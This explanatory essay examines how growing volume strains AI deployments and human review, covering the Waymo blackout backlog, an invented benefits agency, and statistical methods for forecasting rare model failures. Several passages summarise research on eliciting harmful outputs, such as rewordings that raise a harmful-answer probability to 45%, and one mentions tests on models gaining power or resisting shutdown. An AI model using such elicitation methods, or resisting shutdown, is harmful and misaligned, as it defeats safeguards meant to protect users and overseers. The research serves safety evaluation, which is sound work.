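# Reassessing AI deployments as their volume grows, and the limits of human review

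## What it means to run an AI system beyond its design volume

An AI system normally goes into service after a trial. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system rather than the developer that built it, tests it on some number of cases, assigns staff to check part of its work, and approves it. These steps are based on an expected volume, meaning the number of cases, requests or actions the system will handle in a given time. Volume can then grow well past what was expected while the test results, the staff and the approval stay the same. Reassessment means deciding again whether the deployment may continue at its new volume, and on what conditions. Much of the difficulty lies in human review, in which a person checks an AI output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. Adding qualified reviewers is harder than running more copies of the software.

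### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, had 829 driverless taxis working in the area for at least some of the time between noon and 11 p.m., according to its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state bodies that license robotaxis (Waymo, 2026). Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, however, the software sends a request to Remote Assistance, the company's name for staff who answer questions from cars, and the car stands still until an agent confirms that it may go. The car waits because it might otherwise enter the junction when it should not, and the answer usually comes promptly.

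Waymo's remote agents respond when a car's software asks for help, and the software can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at a time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. This ratio of about 43 cars per agent works as long as few cars need an answer at the same moment. How often they need one is not public. Senator Edward Markey sent written questions to Waymo and six other companies, and he said none disclosed how often its remote staff step in, Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

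Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual number. On an ordinary day these requests are scattered, because cars encounter puzzling junctions independently of one another. During the blackout, many cars running the same rule for dark signals met them in the same hours. Waymo called the result a "concentrated spike" in a blog post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and acknowledged that it had created a backlog. Agents answered late, and the cars waiting at junctions for their answers added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the depot.

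A backlog of this kind can make itself worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, pointed to weak systems across the industry for sorting, queuing and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. He warned that these systems can cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so that freeing one car might require freeing another first. Smith was speculating, and he listed other possible causes, including failed wireless links and cars rejecting the advice they received. Waymo's own account supports the overload explanation, and so does its later response. Its representatives told a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026 that the company had since set up a triage scheme for ranking operational problems, according to a summary by the county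 transportation authority, SFCTA.

Waymo at first claimed confidentiality for the number of stalled cars, then disclosed that its fleet had logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. The SFCTA summary and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which cannot be right because there were only 829 cars in the area, averaging nearly two stops each. Waymo adds that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. The total could therefore overstate or understate the backlog, because it includes stops unrelated to dark signals and doesn't show how long each stop lasted.

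*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire. Stalled cars obstructed public transit vehicles in seven incidents, one of which lasted 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, which makes sense because refusing new riders does not move cars already stuck in junctions.

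A second queue formed on the telephone line Waymo runs for emergency services that need a car moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. Emergency calls that day were about 40% above average. SFMTA reports that during an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the line without getting an effective response.

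The city concedes that its staff keep records to run services, not to measure robotaxis, and that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage. The first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, which suggests that overloaded agents were not the only problem.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", saying the company lacked the means to deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo gave a milder but similar explanation. It wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution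 during our early deployment" and was now refining them "to match our current scale". The checks had worked in smaller outages, and on the day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. The difference since early deployment was the size of the fleet. Waymo was on course for over 14 million rides in 2025, more than three times the previous year's number.

To reduce the number of requests, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark signals with less confirmation. To react sooner, it has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. At the March hearing, its staff also described better staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that they could not say how many people had been hired. The first change reduces requests by removing part of a human check. That may well be justified, given how many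 dark signals the cars crossed without trouble, but Waymo has not published test results for the change.

On 23 November 2026 Waymo also suspended its Bay Area service before storms arrived, after several cars had stalled in earlier heavy rain and forced a one-day halt (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). The newspaper does not connect those stalls with remote staff, but the suspension is still an example of the most drastic way a deployer can reduce volume, which is to stop service entirely when conditions leave the range it trusts.

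### Where the design volume hides

A system's design volume is the volume people assumed, explicitly or not, when they tested, staffed and approved it. Usually no single document states it, so anyone who wants to know it has to piece it together.

The size of a system's test partly determines its design volume. A trial on a few thousand cases can reveal only failures common enough to appear in that many cases, so it is better evidence about a system that will handle a few thousand cases than about one that will handle millions. Staffing also partly determines the design volume, because a given number of reviewers working set hours can check only a limited number of outputs. The approval document may contain a forecast of users, a list of sites or the word "pilot". If it contains no figure, the volume on the day of signing is the best available guide to what the signatories had in mind.

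The least visible part is the capacity of the channels that handle problems, such as the complaints desk, the appeals office and the support line. Deployers tend to think of these as customer service, but they should be counted in the system's capacity. When Waymo's telephone line for emergency services jammed, the people best placed to report a blocked street could not get through. Some of this capacity may also belong to other organizations. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand that day, while the city documented at least four incidents. City leaders complained at the March hearing that police and fire crews had become "default roadside assistance". Waymo does not employ these crews and could not plan their time.

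These figures can differ, and the lowest one limits the whole system. Waymo's cars were serving tens of thousands of trips a day in California, and on normal days its agents evidently kept up. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said after the hearing that the company's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Her remark points to a flaw in the common practice of stating design volume as a daily average. The average doesn't show the load in the worst hour, when queues form.

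### Growth, spikes and a rising referral rate

A deployment can exceed its design volume gradually. Each month looks much like the one before, and no single increase prompts anyone to reopen the approval, but after a year the system handles three times as much as it did at the start. Waymo's rides grew this way during 2025.

A system can also exceed its design volume suddenly. A filing deadline, a storm or a change in the law can bring in a month's cases within a week, after which volume falls again. A deployer that looks only at monthly totals may never notice that for several days its reviewers had more cases than they could handle.

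Reviewers' workload can also grow while the volume stays the same. The referral rate is the share of cases that the system or its rules send to a person. It rises if incoming cases become harder, or if somebody changes the rules so that more cases count as doubtful. This route to overload is the easiest to overlook because most deployers watch total use, which stays flat.

The blackout combined the slow route with the hidden one. At 5 p.m. the share of cars requesting help jumped, but the number of cars on the road did not. Waymo had begun to bring some back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Because the fleet had grown over the preceding years, the same share meant more cars needing help. A count of rides that afternoon would not have shown the problem, which is presumably why the alert Waymo has since installed tracks requests.

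### Forms of human review

How much a rise in volume hurts depends on the kind of review the deployer uses. Under approval before action, a person signs off every output before it takes effect, so the work grows in proportion to volume. Under review of referred cases, a person judges only the outputs that the system or a rule flags as doubtful. The work then depends on both volume and the referral rate, and the remaining outputs take effect without anyone seeing them. Waymo's confirmation checks are close to this second form, except that the car's software may reject the human agent's answer, so the agent cannot always change the outcome.

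In a sample audit, people examine randomly chosen cases, usually after the fact, to estimate how often the system fails. The deployer sets the sample size, so the workload need not grow with volume, but an audit does not help people whose cases fall outside the sample. Appeals come from people affected by a decision, and they reach reviewers late. The workload depends on how many people notice that something went wrong and have the energy to object, which may be many fewer than were wronged.

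*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control consists of operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid them in future. By these definitions, approval before action and the review of referred cases are control, while a sample audit and an appeal are oversight. According to the paper, oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control, so an audit that uncovers a fault achieves little if nobody has the authority and the means to stop the system.

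Manheim and Homewood are also wary of the phrase "human in the loop". When a person's job is to approve a decision the machine has in effect already made, they argue, the arrangement makes automation look like human judgement and may do more harm than good. They think good designs exist, but the deployer has to show that the person can understand the case and exercise judgement quickly enough. They also accept that limits built into the system beforehand are sometimes the only workable option, because human oversight would be too slow or too expensive. Growing volume can leave reviewers too little time to exercise judgement. If a reviewer had ten minutes for each case at launch and has two a year later, the review may have become a formality without anyone deciding that it should, even though the job title and written procedure are the same.

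### An invented benefits agency

The following example is invented, because deployers rarely publish enough figures. A benefits agency uses an AI system to sort 2,000 claims a day. The system settles 90% on its own and refers the other 200 to staff. Each review takes 12 minutes, so the referred claims need 40 hours of work a day. Ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on reviews, for a review capacity of 60 hours. The remaining 20 hours are slack, available for busy days, difficult claims or sample audits.

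Before launch, the agency ran 6,000 test claims through the system and found no serious errors, such as refusing money to someone entitled to it. The agency tolerates at most three serious errors a day, however many claims the system handles. At 2,000 claims a day, that limit allows one serious error in about 667 claims. If the volume doubled, the rate of serious errors would have to halve to stay within the limit.

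The agency's approval does not mention volume, but its figures make it possible to work out how each way of exceeding them would affect the reviewers. The last column shows utilisation, which is the number of review hours demanded divided by the number available.

| Situation | Claims a day | Referral rate | Referred claims | Review hours demanded | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 40 | 0.67 |
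| Steady growth by half | 3,000 | 10% | 300 | 60 | 1.00 |
| A spike lasting one day | 6,000 | 10% | 600 | 120 | 2.00 |
| Harder claims, same volume | 2,000 | 15% | 300 | 60 | 1.00 |

At a utilisation of 1, the reviewers have no spare time, and in practice waiting times climb well before that point. The spike leaves 60 hours of work undone at the end of the day. If claims drop straight back to 2,000, the reviewers can clear this backlog in three working days by using their 20 spare hours a day. The change in the last row affects the reviewers as much as a 50% rise in claims would, although the agency's number of claims has not changed.

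### Why human review may give way first

An approval covers a range of use, even if nobody wrote the range down. Within that range, the testing, staffing and support channels have some known relation to the system's daily work. Once use goes beyond it, the deployment is no longer the one that was approved. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, take a similar view of robotaxis. Both argued in a Reuters analysis, published in Insurance Journal as *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, that operators should face further permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA likewise asked for emergency planning duties that grow with the fleet. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking to address.

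The design tacitly assumes adequate human review, and this is arguably often the first such assumption to fail as volume grows, because a deployer can add computing power faster than it can hire and train people who understand the cases. Overloaded software tends to slow down or crash where engineers can see it, but overloaded reviewers may spend less time on each case while the record still shows a completed check.

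The blackout partly supports this, since the cars' driving mostly held up while the remote staff fell behind. But it was an unusual event on one evening at one company, which supplied most of the figures itself. Review also need not be the weakest part of every deployment. The hypothetical agency runs out of reviewers at 3,000 claims a day, but it could exceed its limit of three serious errors at a lower volume, with hours of review time to spare, if the system's true error rate is high enough. The 6,000 clean test claims do not establish that rate.

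## How volume changes the number and likelihood of failures

The agency does not know how often its system makes a serious error, but it can work out what any given error rate would mean at a given volume. Let p be the chance that the system fails on a single case, and N the number of cases it handles in some period. The average number of failures to expect is

N × p

and the chance of at least one failure is

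1 − (1 − p)^N

The second formula is derived from the chance that nothing goes wrong. One case goes well with probability 1 − p, so N cases all go well with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each case has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. A system that handles 2,000 cases a day handles 730,000 a year, so the expected number of failures in a year is 0.73 and the chance of at least one is about 52%. At 20,000 cases a day, the expected number rises to 7.3 and the chance of at least one to over 99.9%, even though the system is just as reliable on each case.

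| Cases a day | Cases a year | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 730,000 | 0.73 | 52% |
| 3,000 | 1,095,000 | 1.10 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 2,190,000 | 2.19 | 89% |
| 20,000 | 7,300,000 | 7.30 | over 99.9% |

When N × p is far below 1, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are almost equal, which makes them easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats both as equal to 1 for a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number is one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none.

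The formula for the expected number of failures is right even if failures come in clumps, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure is right only if failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one case makes a failure on the next no more likely. Errors that repeat across many cases because the same model decides them all violate this assumption.

### What a clean test can rule out

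Both formulas need a value for p, which deployers seldom have. They usually have a test result, often one with no failures, like the benefits agency's test of 6,000 claims.

By the rule of three, if n independent test cases produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure.

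Eypasch (1995), *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations without a single death. Eypasch looked at published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as four in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. The upper bound is higher for a smaller series because there is less evidence, not because the operations were more dangerous.

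According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 trials without a failure to conclude that a failure rate is below 10%, 299 to conclude that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases that the system handles in operation. A test on 6,000 claims from one office in one month may therefore be weaker evidence than its size suggests.

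If the agency's test did meet these conditions, the bound is 3/6,000, or 0.0005, which is one serious error in 2,000 claims. At 2,000 claims a day, the agency cannot exclude an average of one serious error a day. At 6,000 claims a day, it cannot exclude an average of three, which is the most it tolerates in a day. A system with that average would often exceed the limit, because the number of errors varies from day to day. If errors are independent, a system that averages three a day makes more than three on about 35% of days, compared with about 2% for a system that averages one.

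At approval, the test supported an upper bound of one serious error a day. To support the same bound as volume grows, the agency would have to increase testing in proportion. It would need 18,000 test claims with no serious errors at 6,000 claims a day, and 60,000 at 20,000 claims a day.

Sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes roughly three billion runs without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a similar theorem: for any limit on the number of trials a tester can run, there is a harm rate below which finding zero harms is no longer informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The theorem applies to one fixed rule for what counts as harm. Under a stricter rule that includes borderline outputs,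 more outputs count as harm, and the rate can rise enough for a test to be informative.

Such a bound can also mislead when people treat it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that an upper bound chosen for caution may backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation or decision. They recommend combining the test results with other knowledge about the likely rate. Suppose the agency's clerks make a serious error in one claim out of 2,500, a rate of 0.0004. Comparing that with the system's bound of 0.0005 would favour the clerks. Yet a system as error-prone as the clerks would have had only about a 9% chance of processing 6,000 claims without a serious error, so the evidence, if anything, favours the system.

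### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A pass-or-fail result does not show how close the system came to failing, which matters most when use far exceeds testing. If a chat model's safeguards fail on about one in every hundred million prompts, a tester who tries a million will most likely see no failures, but ten billion prompts in use will include about 100 that defeat the safeguards, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

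*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of predicting such failures from near misses. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The method starts from the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single output shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused during the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

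The next step converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and puts probabilities of very different sizes on a workable scale. A probability of one in a million scores about −2.63, and one in 10,000 scores about −2.22.

The team then ranks the test queries by score. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score higher than ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

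log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.

Extending the line gives the forecast. In a deployment of n queries, the score of interest is Q(n), which one query in n exceeds. By definition the share above it is 1/n, whose logarithm is −log n. Substituting this into the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

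Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

To turn the score back into a probability, compute exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last line, where it should be log n + b. This is probably a misprint, because the approximation in their appendix implies the plus sign, and Schwarzer and Niekum use it when they restate the method. The formula as printed gives badly wrong forecasts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−6, the highest is 10^−4, and the scores in between lie on a straight line. From the one-in-100 query to the one-in-1,000 query, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it falls by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries. At 10,000 queries the exponent is about 2.67, so the worst query has roughly one chance in 460 of producing the behaviour. At 100,000 queries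 it has one chance in 60. With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would instead be over 99%.

The same forecasts give the chance that at least one output in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. The calculation follows 1 − (1 − p)^N, but uses a separate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

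For the main experiments, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, and it also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output for up to 500,000 queries. The team had already computed the probabilities for the larger sets, so it could compare each forecast with the true value.

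The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and those from 900 queries to 90,000 were 86% of the time. However, the average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that the other 28% of forecasts missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for someone deciding whether to allow growth. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

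To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for harmful answers in general. A smaller experiment sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecast predicted three-quarters of the cases in which some query in the larger set had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did. Another experiment gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power or resisting shutdown, using 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The predicted probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, although a model's choice between two written options may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

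The method assumes that the queries in use differ from the test queries only in number. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may put a model to new uses. They also never tested the method on a deployment more than a thousand times the size of the test. They suggest also applying it to a live system, using new queries to keep correcting the line and to estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk.

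The forecasts can be too low even when the kind of query stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real user prompts, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They randomly split the prompts into a test set and a simulated deployment. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one split, chosen because the error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest risk among another 2,050. Although the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

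Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a type of prompt can be common enough to appear in the deployment but too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. If those prompts carry no information about the rare ones, a better method of drawing the line cannot fix the problem. They therefore propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. A developer could attempt such training, but a deployer that buys a finished system usually cannot.

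### Rare outputs and unseen queries

Small elicitation probabilities are hard to measure because it takes a great many sampled outputs to see even one failure. Angell and colleagues first measured how many failures can be missed by checking only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When the models answered each request once, always picking the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

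They then found a way to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful outputs more often, then sample from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, they weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 outputs were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's internal workings and relies on another model to judge which outputs are harmful.

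Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 innocuous rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from about one in 5,000 with the original wording to 45% with the most effective rewording. If a benefits system reads free text, two claimants in the same circumstances might face very different error rates because they word their descriptions differently. A test with only one description of each situation would not reveal this difference.

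Angell and colleagues also report that their estimates closely predicted worst-case risk on unseen queries. They pooled 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, 25 for each, and randomly assigned 30% to evaluation and 70% to a simulated deployment. With that many rewordings, every request almost certainly appeared in both sets, so the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already evaluated. The test therefore provides no evidence about new kinds of requests, which tend to appear as volume grows.

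A third approach gives up realistic queries to reach rarer events. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of runaway outputs, such as extremely long or endlessly repetitive ones. They break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, three steps that each have a probability of one in ten make up an event with a probability of one in 1,000. This let them estimate the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations and without access to the model's internals. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, and they state that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use. They also note that OpenAI's simulation of real deployments, which uses realistic conversations, becomes less precise as events get rarer. A deployer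 must therefore choose between methods that resemble its own use and methods that can detect the rarest failures.

### A small share of 800 million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The post doesn't give the total number of users, but Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts it at more than 800 million a week, so even this small rate amounts to about 1.2 million people. If staff spent ten minutes on each person, the work would take 200,000 hours a week, which is the full-time work of about 5,000 people.

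These figures measure distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused, and many of these people would presumably have been in distress without it. OpenAI separately reports that, on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses complied with the company's standards, compared with 77% for its predecessor. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would be a mistake, because OpenAI selected those conversations for their high likelihood of going wrong.

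The company estimates that the rate of responses falling short of its standards in ordinary use fell by 65%, but it does not publish the rate itself, so nobody outside can calculate how many people received an inadequate response. Growth can easily offset an improvement of this size. A 65% cut leaves 35% of the former rate, so if the number of such conversations grew a little less than threefold, there would be as many inadequate responses as before.

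The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers a lot, and that a system sensitive enough to find most of the relevant conversations will also flag some harmless ones. With 800 million users, a detector that flagged one unaffected person in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 800,000 people, more than half of the estimated total.

### When benefits grow as fast as harms

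This arithmetic does not prove that growth makes a deployment worse. If every case brings some benefit and some risk, tripling the cases triples both, and the balance between them stays the same. At 6,000 claims a day, the agency may make three times as many serious errors, but it also pays three times as many people promptly. If the agency capped the system's volume, clerks or an older program would have to handle the remaining claims, with errors of their own, or the claimants would wait. On this view, the agency's limit of three serious errors a day makes little sense, because it requires a lower error rate when the agency handles more claims.

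The objection is sound as long as the error rate, the benefit of each case and the seriousness of each error do not depend on volume. A rising count of failures is not, by itself, a reason to stop. But the agency has limited evidence about its error rate, since a clean test of 6,000 claims is compatible with any rate from zero up to one in 2,000. This uncertainty alone does not change whether the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms, because both grow in proportion to volume, but it matters because people learn about a system as they use it. Suppose the true rate is one in 2,000 and the agency takes 30 days to discover this. At 2,000 claims a day, it will have made about 30 serious errors, and at 20,000 about 300. With slower growth, the agency would have found the fault after fewer people were affected. However, a busier system also reveals rare faults sooner, provided someone is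 looking for them.

When a harm cannot be undone, it is doubtful that comparing total benefits and harms is enough. According to *R-BED*, a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out ambulances, which occasionally kill people in traffic. It is easier to defend the view that a deployer may reasonably set an absolute limit on the chance of such a harm, since prompt payments to thousands of claimants do not compensate one who loses her home after a wrong refusal. Volume affects whether a deployment stays within that limit. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per case is about as likely as not to occur within a year at 2,000 cases a day, and nearly certain at 20,000. The limit is still justified by the severity of the harm, because the chance of at least one failure grows more slowly than volume does.

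Shared errors also disrupt the proportion, because an appeals office that can correct three unrelated mistakes a day may be unable to handle 3,000 identical ones in a week.

The error rate also rises when reviewers have more claims than they can check properly. When the agency tested its system, it counted a referral as a safe outcome because it assumed a person would then decide the claim. Suppose the system's suggested decision is seriously wrong in one of every 100 referred claims, and reviewers with enough time catch nine out of ten of these errors. That catch rate may be optimistic. *R-BED* cautions against assuming that two safeguards fail independently, and reviewers might catch none of the errors if the claims that mislead the system also mislead them.

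On the optimistic assumption, 200 referred claims a day contain two wrong suggestions, and 0.2 serious errors a day reach claimants. At 6,000 claims a day the system refers 600, but staff have time to review only 300. If the agency holds the rest back, people wait longer for their money. If it lets the suggested decisions stand, the 300 reviewed claims produce 0.3 serious errors a day and the 300 unreviewed ones produce 3. Tripling the volume has then raised serious errors from referred claims more than sixteenfold, to 3.3 a day. That is above the agency's limit even if the system makes no mistakes in the claims it settles on its own.

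## Why a system can behave differently when it is used more

Multiplying an error rate by the number of cases assumes that the rate stays the same as the number grows. The rate may change because reviewers become overloaded, or because growth brings in claims unlike those in the trial and gives people more reason to look for weak spots. Growth also repeats a single mistake in many cases, which may overwhelm the offices that have to deal with the errors.

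### New kinds of cases

The benefits agency might begin with employees who have lost a job and later add the self-employed, whose income is irregular. Suppose the system makes a serious error in one of every 2,000 claims from former employees and one of every 200 from the self-employed. At 2,000 claims a day, all from former employees, it makes an average of one serious error a day. If the agency grows to 6,000 claims a day, 1,000 of them from the self-employed, the average is 2.5 serious errors on claims from former employees and 5 on claims from the self-employed. Volume has tripled, but serious errors have risen from 1 a day to 7.5. A trial of 6,000 claims from former employees would not have revealed the higher error rate for the self-employed.

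As a system's use grows, the cases it is meant to find can also become a smaller share of those it checks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospital stays. The model flagged 62% of these stays and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the others, or about six false alerts for every true one. Suppose a hospital extended the model to wards where sepsis is half as common. Even if the 62% and 12.4% rates stayed the same, staff would get about twelve false alerts for every true one. They would have nearly as many alerts to check per hundred patients, but only half as many would be true.

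### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

The mix of cases can change even while volume falls. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients and alerts staff when a score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the week beginning three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case with the week beginning three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Two weeks later, there were 1,504 alerts a day.

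Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been right, but Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, so the response may not suit patients with a viral disease. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The pause stopped true alerts as well as false ones, although nobody had yet shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improve patients' outcomes.

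Review load can therefore exceed what the review process was designed to handle, even while volume falls. If the same changes happened at the benefits agency, claims would fall from 2,000 to 1,300 a day, but referrals would rise from 200 to 286 a day and the reviewers' utilisation would rise from 0.67 to 0.95.

### One mistake, many copies

When one model decides every case, its mistakes tend to repeat. The expected number of failures is still N × p, but the actual number varies much more from day to day. Let f be the correlation between cases, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the claims always go wrong together. With independent errors, the variance of the number of failures (the average squared distance from its mean) is N × p × (1 − p). Correlation adds a term of f × p × (1 − p) for each case paired with each of the N − 1 others, so the variance becomes

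N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)f]

The square root of this is the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average. The table uses an error rate of 0.0005, the highest rate the agency's test could not rule out, and assumes a correlation of 0.01.

| Claims a day | Average serious errors a day | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
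| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 (1.0 times the average) | 4.6 (4.6 times the average) |
| 20,000 | 10 | 3.2 (0.32 times the average) | 45 (4.5 times the average) |

When errors are independent, a larger agency has more predictable days, because bad luck on some claims offsets good luck on others. Shared errors hardly average out, because the extra claims mostly repeat whatever the system is already getting right or wrong that day. Once N is large, the standard deviation is roughly N × √(f × p × (1 − p)), so it grows in proportion to volume, as the average does.

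These figures could come from a system that makes no serious errors on 20 days out of 21. On the remaining day some fault, perhaps a revised form that the system misreads, causes serious errors in just over 1% of claims. That is 21 errors at 2,000 claims a day and 210 at 20,000. The agency would break its limit of three a day on only one day in 21, whereas with independent errors it would do so on 99% of days at 20,000 claims. But an appeals office with enough staff for ten cases a day would need three weeks to deal with 210.

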